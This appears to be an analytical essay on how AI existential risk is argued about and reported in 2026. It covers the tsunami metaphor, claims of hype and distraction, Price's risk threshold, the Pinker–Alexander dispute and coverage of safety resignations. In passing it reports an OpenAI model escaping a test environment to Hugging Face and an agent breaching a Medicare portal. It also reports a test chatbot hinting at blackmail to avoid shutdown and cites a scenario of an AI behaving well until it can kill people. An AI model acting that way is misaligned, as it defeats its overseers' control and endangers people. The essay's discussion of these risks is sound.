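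Their best argument, though, is about competition. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that technology only opens a door, and that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the group must eventually follow or lose its resources to the rival.

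Dafoe's main case is Japan. He says that early in the Tokugawa period, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The policy lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships that moved upwind without sails, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years Japan had a new regime determined to modernize.

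Dafoe also explains why people like O'Connor see choice everywhere. Researchers who study workplaces and inventors up close tend to conclude that individual decisions matter, while those who study change over centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some notice that wind and stones make ripples, another notices that the water rises and falls with the moon, and all of them are right. O'Connor's miners could therefore have real control over their location tags but none over whether mining becomes automated. Dafoe worries that telling people otherwise will give them "a naive model of what's possible" and lead them to waste effort where it can't succeed.

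The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, go much further. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which people can delay with barriers but not stop. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart, discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

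These coincidences show that no single inventor is indispensable, but not that governments acting together are powerless, since no government was trying to prevent aluminum or the telephone. Barnett and colleagues do discuss restraint, arguing that the United States could do without new nuclear power because coal and gas were available, but that countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them. They also say that human cloning, which the world has in effect given up, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is a reasonable point, but it leaves their theory hard to refute, because defenders can always say that an abandoned technology had a substitute or offered too little benefit in the short term.

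They also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. By Dafoe's account, Japan did without guns for two centuries. The concession matters more than they suggest, because a delay of even twenty years in building dangerous AI would give researchers time to make it safer. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change the timing.

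The argument from competition rules out the reply that each company or country can simply choose to stop, but it leaves open an agreement that binds all the competitors, as the screenwriters' contract bound all the big studios. In remarks that O'Connor quotes, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah similarly said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics "that the incentives cannot bend". The tsunami metaphor hides the possibility of a binding agreement, because a wave involves no parties who could make one.

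### A claim about readers

O'Connor is right that AI isn't a natural force, but this alone doesn't make the metaphor harmful, since most people know that companies build AI. The harm she describes depends on what people conclude when they hear the word "tsunami". If it makes them favor preparing for AI over controlling it, her objection holds even when the speaker wants AI controlled.

The Financial Times column *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami* fits her account very well. It opens with policymakers standing on a dark beach, listening for the next wave, and closes with the hope that everyone can swim. It recommends better social security for the self-employed and paid leave for training, which Sweden offers at 80 percent of salary up to a limit. None of its proposals would slow AI or restrict how employers use it. O'Connor also drew on Sweden, but for co-determination, which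 does restrict employers. However, Suleyman used the wave image throughout a book and still argued for containment, and the columnist may have picked the image because preparation was already the subject. Belief in inevitability also affects people differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) links it to centralized control among people worried about existential risk, to rejection of regulation among those who want AI to move faster, and to despair of reform among some critics.

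None of these critics tested the claim on readers, a limit Barkett acknowledges. Researchers could test it with a survey experiment using three versions of an article, which describe AI as an approaching wave, as something companies are racing to build, and in plain terms. They would need to ask readers separately about preparation, such as retraining and compensation, and about control, such as limits on what companies may develop or use. If O'Connor is right, the wave version should lower support for control relative to preparation. Asking only how worried readers are would miss this effect. The wave version could also have the opposite effect, because the readers it frightens might be the most eager to stop the people building AI.

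## The case that alarm about AI is hype, distraction or failed forecast

O'Connor objects mainly to the image of a wave, but other critics think the alarm itself is mistaken. There was a lot of alarm in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

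Critics argue that AI companies profit from sounding dangerous, that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, and that earlier warnings have proved wrong. Articles often treat these claims as a single argument, although each needs different evidence. For example, a company could profit from a true warning, and a forecast could fail without having distracted anyone.

### Who gains from a frightening story

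In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes a better case than most that alarm about AI is hype, because he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote, but argues that sincere alarm still helps the industry. It can help sell AI, since a product that might end civilization must be very powerful, and it can hide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

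His example is an accident at OpenAI, in which a model escaped what was meant to be a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many reports described the model as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. They could also have switched the model off at any time, had they been watching. Describing the model as having "gone rogue" shifts blame for a security failure from the company to the machine, much as the word "tsunami" makes a business decision seem like a natural event.

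Ball's Prospect essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He says Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and has come to believe it. Interviewers therefore treat anyone who works on AI as an authority on human extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wanted someone to ask how Hubinger had arrived at the number.

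Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to put a percentage on the end of humanity. A percentage without an argument is weak evidence. That is a reason to ask for the argument behind the number, but Ball sometimes writes as though there were none.

Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, makes the cruder accusation that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He says the "doomers" spent the decade to 2023 predicting mass unemployment, then switched to predicting extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. Messer also has a commercial interest in AI, as a co-founder of Collective[i], which makes AI software for forecasting sales.

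His history is also wrong. AI companies have certainly spread the story of existential risk, but they didn't invent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that made the case for existential risk famous, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball himself mentions the book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, though both count against his claim that the industry imposed the story.

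Some people with nothing to sell are also alarmed about AI, which would be surprising if the alarm were mainly a sales technique. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, told its president in a letter that they were extremely concerned about the pace of AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, responded to the suspicion that such worries are "just hype from the AI companies" by saying that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves. The organizers excluded people with ties to the industry, so Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

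*Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, which described how the leading models had gone in three months from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. The signatories had watched this happen in their own field, so they are good independent witnesses to the speed of AI progress. They are less independent on extinction, because the letter followed warnings from AI executives about a 10 percent chance of it. They also have a stake, since AI threatens the work they love, but that gives them no reason to promote it.

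The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to doubt warnings about AI. In January 2025 he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. In September Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute on AI safety. Tsimerman had given up mathematical research right after winning a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had put off thinking about it, partly because he feared what he might then feel obliged to do. He now calls his old objections "layer-1" arguments, meaning those that occur to people first and already have standard replies. He is still very uncertain, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk find answers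 to those replies.

Ball could say that outsiders such as Gowers have absorbed the industry's story, and he does write that the public has been "groomed for years" to respond with awe. But then no warning could count against the theory, because it would treat insiders' warnings as marketing and outsiders' warnings as evidence that the marketing worked.

The hype argument also doesn't easily account for the AI companies that campaign against the alarm. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies depend on. He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspects the motives of AI leaders who warn of one, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron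 Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors regulation, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By October, Hashim and Irwin reported, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without a new donation and safety groups had become a major source of campaign money. Brockman had also told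 his staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

The online campaign against the alarm grew quickly after Coxon's thread, which drew 173 million views. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI. He found that many of the loudest accounts had ties to AI investors, their political groups or the White House. Johnston is an AI safety advocate himself. Because he found the accounts by searching for the message he was studying, he can't say what share of all skepticism comes from the industry. He also found critics who posted often but had no known ties to it, including some on the left who call the fears industry hype. But the investors and political groups he identified were attacking the warnings, so they were not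 trying to sell AI by making it sound deadly.

Companies in the AI industry do not all benefit from alarm. A frightening story may help a company that presents itself as careful and hurt a chipmaker whose customers might have to slow down. Anyone who discounts a warning because of its source should therefore justify doing so company by company, and apply the same test to people who offer reassurance. Motive matters most when there is little evidence beyond someone's word, as with Hubinger's percentage, and much less when the evidence is a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

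### What talk of extinction displaces

In a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", Nature's editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to "a magician's sleight of hand". That summer the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as harms that AI tools were already causing. Ball's 2026 list adds fraud, images of child abuse and the violation of artists' copyright.

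The distraction argument is older than ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and education for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars felt that the dominant stories swing between AI as a threat and AI as a cure-all, and that both extremes distract the public from what the technology can really do. They saw too few stories about ordinary uses and about what people might want from AI. The interviews show what these scholars believed about the public, but it would take an experiment to test whether hearing about superintelligence makes people less concerned about bias.

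The strongest version of the distraction argument is that time and attention are limited. A legislature has only so many hours, a newspaper has one front page, and a researcher who works on containing a superintelligence is not working on fraud. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making ordinary security worse. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made real harms worse, though he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career.

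These claims are plausible, but they concern different limited resources, and one could be true without the others. A legislature could run out of time while voters still have room to worry about more. These resources can also grow, since a frightening story can bring a subject new money and attention. Some work also addresses both current and future risks. If OpenAI had contained its model properly, it would have prevented an ordinary hacking incident and gained practice in containing a more dangerous system.

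People who want opposite policies use the same word, "distraction". Nature's editors wanted action on present risks and feared that the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that Huang used the word for fears about existential threats, which he said were "not grounded on science". A reader who agrees that extinction is a distraction still has to ask what the speaker wants to discuss instead, and whether that includes any rules for AI companies.

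The argument that alarm about AI is a distraction can't show that the risk is small, because it assumes so. Something is a distraction only if it matters less than what it displaces. If AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, it would be strange to call alarm about it a distraction from copyright.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price took up that assumption in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to Nature. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price helped found a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

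Price begins with how institutions handle mistakes. Emergency rooms examine many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid imprisoning an innocent one. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error would do more harm. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly discussing one, so Price puts the heavier burden on people who want to set the subject aside.

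His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals could fail in cold weather, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours against it. A NASA manager answered, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the agency's engineers put the figure at about one in 100.

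Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. It is only an upper limit because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, while a one-in-100 chance of losing a crew of seven amounts to 0.07.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has an objective probability of an AI disaster. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that people who have to make a choice must work with rough expert judgments. The second objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and claims that refusing will cause an astronomically large harm. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, you should hand it over, and do the same for anyone else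 who threatens a large enough harm. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That answer relies on numbers like Hubinger's, which Ball thinks have no basis. But Price doesn't need them to be accurate. Someone who thinks Hubinger's 10 percent is a thousand times too high still puts the risk at one in 10,000, a thousand times worse than the airline standard. To put it below that standard, a skeptic would have to be extraordinarily confident about a technology that keeps surprising its makers.

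Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other possible catastrophes also meet a threshold this low, so a government can't use the principle to decide how to divide its time among them. The principle also concerns whether to take a risk seriously, a decision with less at stake than whether to halt AI research for ten years. A false alarm that leads to a long halt could delay medicines that people need. Price's argument therefore doesn't justify any particular policy, but it does refute the demand in Nature's headline that people stop talking about the risk.

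### "Effectively proven wrong"

The third argument is that past forecasts have failed. If people keep announcing that a machine as capable as a human is almost here, and it doesn't arrive, others will reasonably stop listening. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared to a PhD-level expert in everything. The launch had technical bugs, and many users found the model no better than the one it replaced. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

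That December, MIT Technology Review published replies drawn from interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. In the opening, reprinted in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most of them said their estimates of when dangerous systems will arrive had moved slightly later over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said experts used to expect AGI in many decades, but most now expected it within 20 years. She thought even 30 years would be soon enough to justify a great deal of work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn’t about imminence."

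Russell's reply is sound as an argument, because if a machine that people can't control would be dangerous whenever it arrives, a delay makes the danger less urgent but no smaller. The reply is less convincing as a description of the public debate. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and dates like that are a large part of why warnings get on television. People who use near dates to gain attention can't fairly dismiss those dates as irrelevant once they pass.

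Krishnan, however, had not waited for any date to pass. He took one disappointing product as proof about the years ahead, and within about a year that evidence no longer supported his conclusion. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Tao (2026) posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration also criticizes how AI companies are going about this work, so it was not advertising for the industry. Solving such problems falls short of AGI, which is still a forecast, but events have not refuted that forecast.

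Warnings about jobs have a weaker record, and Messer has real evidence against them. He puts American unemployment at 4.5 percent in August 2026, far below what mass job losses would produce. Anthropic's economists found in March 2026 that unemployment had not detectably risen among the workers most exposed to AI, and a Danish study of 25,000 employees reached a similar result. Radiologists, whom Hinton expected AI to replace, have more work than ever. These figures count against anyone who said mass unemployment would already be here, but not yet against Amodei, who predicted in January 2026 that entry-level office jobs would be disrupted within one to five years. The Anthropic study is also hard to reconcile with Messer's main thesis, since a company that profited from fear would have little reason to publish it.

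Employment figures can't test a forecast of extinction, and a year without catastrophe barely tests one. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent over a decade, with the same risk every year, or about 1 percent a year. Someone who gives equal odds to that forecast and to there being no risk should, after one uneventful year, lower her confidence in the forecast from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent. One such year is therefore little reason to mock people who give warnings, but they also can't gain much credibility from forecasts of extinction alone. For that, they need to make predictions that could be proved wrong sooner, about what AI systems will be able to do and how they will behave.

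### Pinker on safety and doom

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has combined many of these doubts into one position. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), written to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate, he accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous". His essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) followed in November and discusses, among other things, "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

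Pinker argues that safety is a normal part of engineering. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard," he wrote in a reply to Russell, which appears in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He said that people who fear AI imagine a powerful technology without safeguards and then announce that it needs them. In his view, nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips regardless of the harm to people, because engineers never design anything complex that way.

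The argument is a good reply to the paperclip story, but the Hugging Face accident is hard to fit into it, because OpenAI had safeguards and switched them off for a test. Mitchell's account counts equally against the idea that the model broke free through some superhuman power and the idea that engineers will always keep safeguards on.

Pinker sees doom, on the other hand, as a product of the imagination. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". The mathematics behind this is sound. If a disaster needs seven things to happen, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of less than 1 percent. A vivid, detailed story therefore feels more likely than it is.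 But if several different chains lead to the same disaster, their probabilities add up. Even a chance of just under 1 percent is almost 80,000 times Price's airline standard. Pinker could dismiss the risk only if some links in the chain were close to impossible.

He attacks the superintelligence link hardest. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, which takes time. He thinks people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit.

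In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in October, Alexander (2026) answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent again. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, in animals and in AI. The models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to stop just short of human ability.

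Alexander also went through Pinker's own forecasts. If failed forecasts discredit the people who make them, they discredit skeptics as well. In 2022 the two men debated why the models of the time failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected bigger models to solve the problem and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved it. In 2023 Pinker wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander could now point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

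Alexander has the stronger argument about ability, but it doesn't establish that a very able system would want to get rid of people, or could. Pinker's November essay opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI waits until it appears to be safe, cures most diseases, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker also cites Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in five and one in three. He notes that the forecast's single most likely year, 2027, was only weeks away, although the killing in the scenario comes three years later.

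In an early satirical response to the essay, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) awards the two men points in Rand's voice. Pinker gets one for describing Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points". The fictional Rand also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

Pinker and Alexander still disagree about what regulation has to achieve. Makers of food processors could improve their safety guards after people got hurt, and Pinker's comparison depends on AI companies being able to do the same. Alexander fears a failure that leaves nobody to make the improvement. OpenAI's accident is consistent with both views. The damage was limited and engineers could learn from it, as Pinker would expect, but the AI in Alexander's scenario behaves well until it no longer needs to, so people should expect a run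 of small, fixable accidents even if he is right.

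## How worried technologists are portrayed

Pinker and Alexander argued mainly about each other's claims, but much of the journalism on AI risk is about the people who make such claims: who pays them, what they read, how they dress and why they quit their jobs. This coverage can give readers a firm opinion of those people without helping them judge whether the claims are right.

### The word "doomer"

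In the 2000s, people on internet forums called one another doomers over fears that the world would run short of oil. In arguments about climate change, a doomer is usually someone who thinks it is too late to act. In the AI debate, the word covers anyone who thinks the technology could cause a catastrophe, whether they put the chance at 5 percent or 95 percent.

Worried researchers supplied some of the vocabulary themselves. They ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe, and the entrepreneur Liron Shapira hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. But many dislike being called doomers. MIT Technology Review used the word in the headline of its December 2025 article, then acknowledged that many of these people prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates. Their objection is reasonable, because climate doomers have given up, while these people campaign for laws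 and treaties that would be useless if disaster were certain. Giving a serious estimate of the risk also doesn't mean expecting disaster, since Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent leaves room for a nearly 90 percent chance that humanity survives the decade.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump use "doomer" to attack the whole AI safety community. They accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. David Sacks, who has left the White House and started his own AI super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

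Sacks's explanation doesn't fit the polling very well. The same article cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk last among its potential concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. People also had more immediate reasons to resent the industry, which didn't depend on warnings from doomers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and that 77 percent of respondents in a later survey worried about rising electricity rates.

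### Believers and science-fiction fans

In July 2023 the Washington Post described how billionaires' money was drawing students at Stanford and other elite universities into work on AI risk, and quoted critics who compared the concern to religion. Writers have since commonly applied the comparison to people on both sides of the AI debate. A humorous list of reasons to hate AI in The Irish Times (2025) described the people building it as "strange, detached billionaires" with "a utopian and religious zeal", who expect AI to solve every problem or destroy everyone and think the gamble worthwhile.

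Other writers compare worried technologists to doomsday prophets. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) presents them in its headline as selling an old fear, and says that humanity "can be stupid but it is not mad". The same paper's *AI apocalypse?* (October 2026) calls the end of the world "one of humanity's oldest catch cries". The long record of failed doomsday predictions is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

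The comparison with religion has some substance, because people who share friends, jargon, donors and sometimes houses can talk each other into beliefs. If a hundred of them put the risk at 10 percent, their estimates are not independent, and a reporter who describes their world helps readers judge how much weight to give those estimates. For the same reason, a worried person from outside that world, such as Gowers, deserves extra attention.

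*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of the worried technologist as a science-fiction fan. This master's thesis at the London School of Economics examines how British news presents AI as an existential risk. Horváthová used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of a few articles for whose views they promote and whose they leave out. She finds that news stories about AI often refer to the same films and novels that once seemed pure speculation, and asks how far the fears are "mere echoes of science fiction". She also draws on research into technological myths and the money they can raise. Around the turn of the century, for example, investors would fund virtually anything that claimed a link to the internet. Her account therefore closely links the portrayal of technologists as science-fiction fans to their portrayal as salesmen.

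An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Portraying people as a group also tends to obscure the differences between them. Horváthová describes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as Nick Bostrom's, but the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it, and Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute. The error is small, but it is easy to make when a writer has decided that all these people belong together.

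Newspapers often introduce the film references, rather than the worried technologists they cover. The "doomsday merchants" column asked whether humanity would share the fate of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) carried a picture caption assuring readers that AI "may not end up like the Terminator". These references may lead readers to think that the technologists' fears come from films.

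### Paid messengers

The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article is about a newer figure, the sponsored influencer. It opens at a party on "an AstroTurf lawn" in Berkeley, California, where a crowd of video makers hooted as Jeffrey Ladish rolled up to the stage on inline skates, in a muscle tank. Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. The party marked the end of an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The AstroTurf may be an incidental detail, but Americans also use the word for a fake grassroots campaign.

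The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media program the year before, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Despite the sponsorship, Green told the newspaper that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

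Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel with more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to keep itself running. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it drew 10 million views. The change of title is a better guide to how far such videos can be trusted than their funding is.

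The institute's $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, about a hundredth of what Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, started with. But that comparison understates the safety side's funding, because wealthy donors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take existential risk seriously. Within the movement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said there was a real risk of members becoming "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complained that money on both sides had polarized the field while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

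The article says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, but it names no survey. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad. When asked specifically about losing control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10 percent. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so these were rough guesses. The article's claim and the survey results can both be true, because a danger need not be imminent to have a 5 percent chance of happening. But the article's claim makes Ladish look like a crank, when the survey results would make him look like a somewhat more pessimistic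 member of his profession.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Lehane's worry has some basis, because a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone could persuade himself that violence is self-defense. People who warn of extinction have good reason to condemn violence clearly and often. But a post about a book doesn't establish why someone committed a crime, and the book could be right even if it did inspire the attack. Altman signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so Lehane can't easily treat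 the claim itself as incitement and would have to point to particular words that go further.

### One resignation, many headlines

By 2026, safety resignations had almost become a familiar kind of news story. In February, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left within a week, which Tech Brew (2026) called "loud quitting". Its writer teased Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, whose two-page resignation letter came "complete with footnotes" and who planned to study poetry. Sharma's post got about a million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024 and more than 100 million within days for Coxon's.

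Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data before its developers refine its behavior. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), agreed and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

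Many outlets ran this as a warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described "chilling concerns". Axios' *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published the same day, and Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) both called Coxon a whistleblower. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called him a "doomsayer". CNN's reporters were wearier. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman wrote that "another AI employee" had quit and that his claims, however alarming, were "also not new".

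Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" is generous, since, as Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out, he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoted Krietzberg and added that Coxon had produced no emails or screenshots, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thought Coxon's argument more specific than the summaries suggested. The critics were right that he had offered little anyone could check, but they might have looked harder at Hubinger's reply. Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment, said his company has no plan for aligning what it is racing to build, which gives a regulator a specific question to ask.

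"Doomsayer" is unfair in the other direction because it makes a forecast sound like a personality trait. An experiment could test how much these words matter by giving people the same article with Coxon described as a whistleblower, a doomsayer or a former employee. Researchers would have to ask separately whether people trust him and how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a label might damage his reputation without making anyone feel safer.

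Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." A report in Fortune (2026) printed his denial alongside the skeptics' suspicion. The timing gave them some reason for it, since Anthropic was weeks from a planned stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. But Coxon is unlikely to have been promoting the company, since, according to Mills, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

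Coxon's sacrifice is not evidence against Ball's point that even sincere alarm can help the industry. According to the summary above O'Connell (2026), *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, apocalyptic ideas "serve the sector's abysmal hunger for investment capital". Testing that claim means looking at what investors did after the warning, not at Coxon's finances.

The computer scientist Cal Newport read the same posts in a third way. Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He presented the statement as a threat rather than a warning because Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, is itself developing AI.

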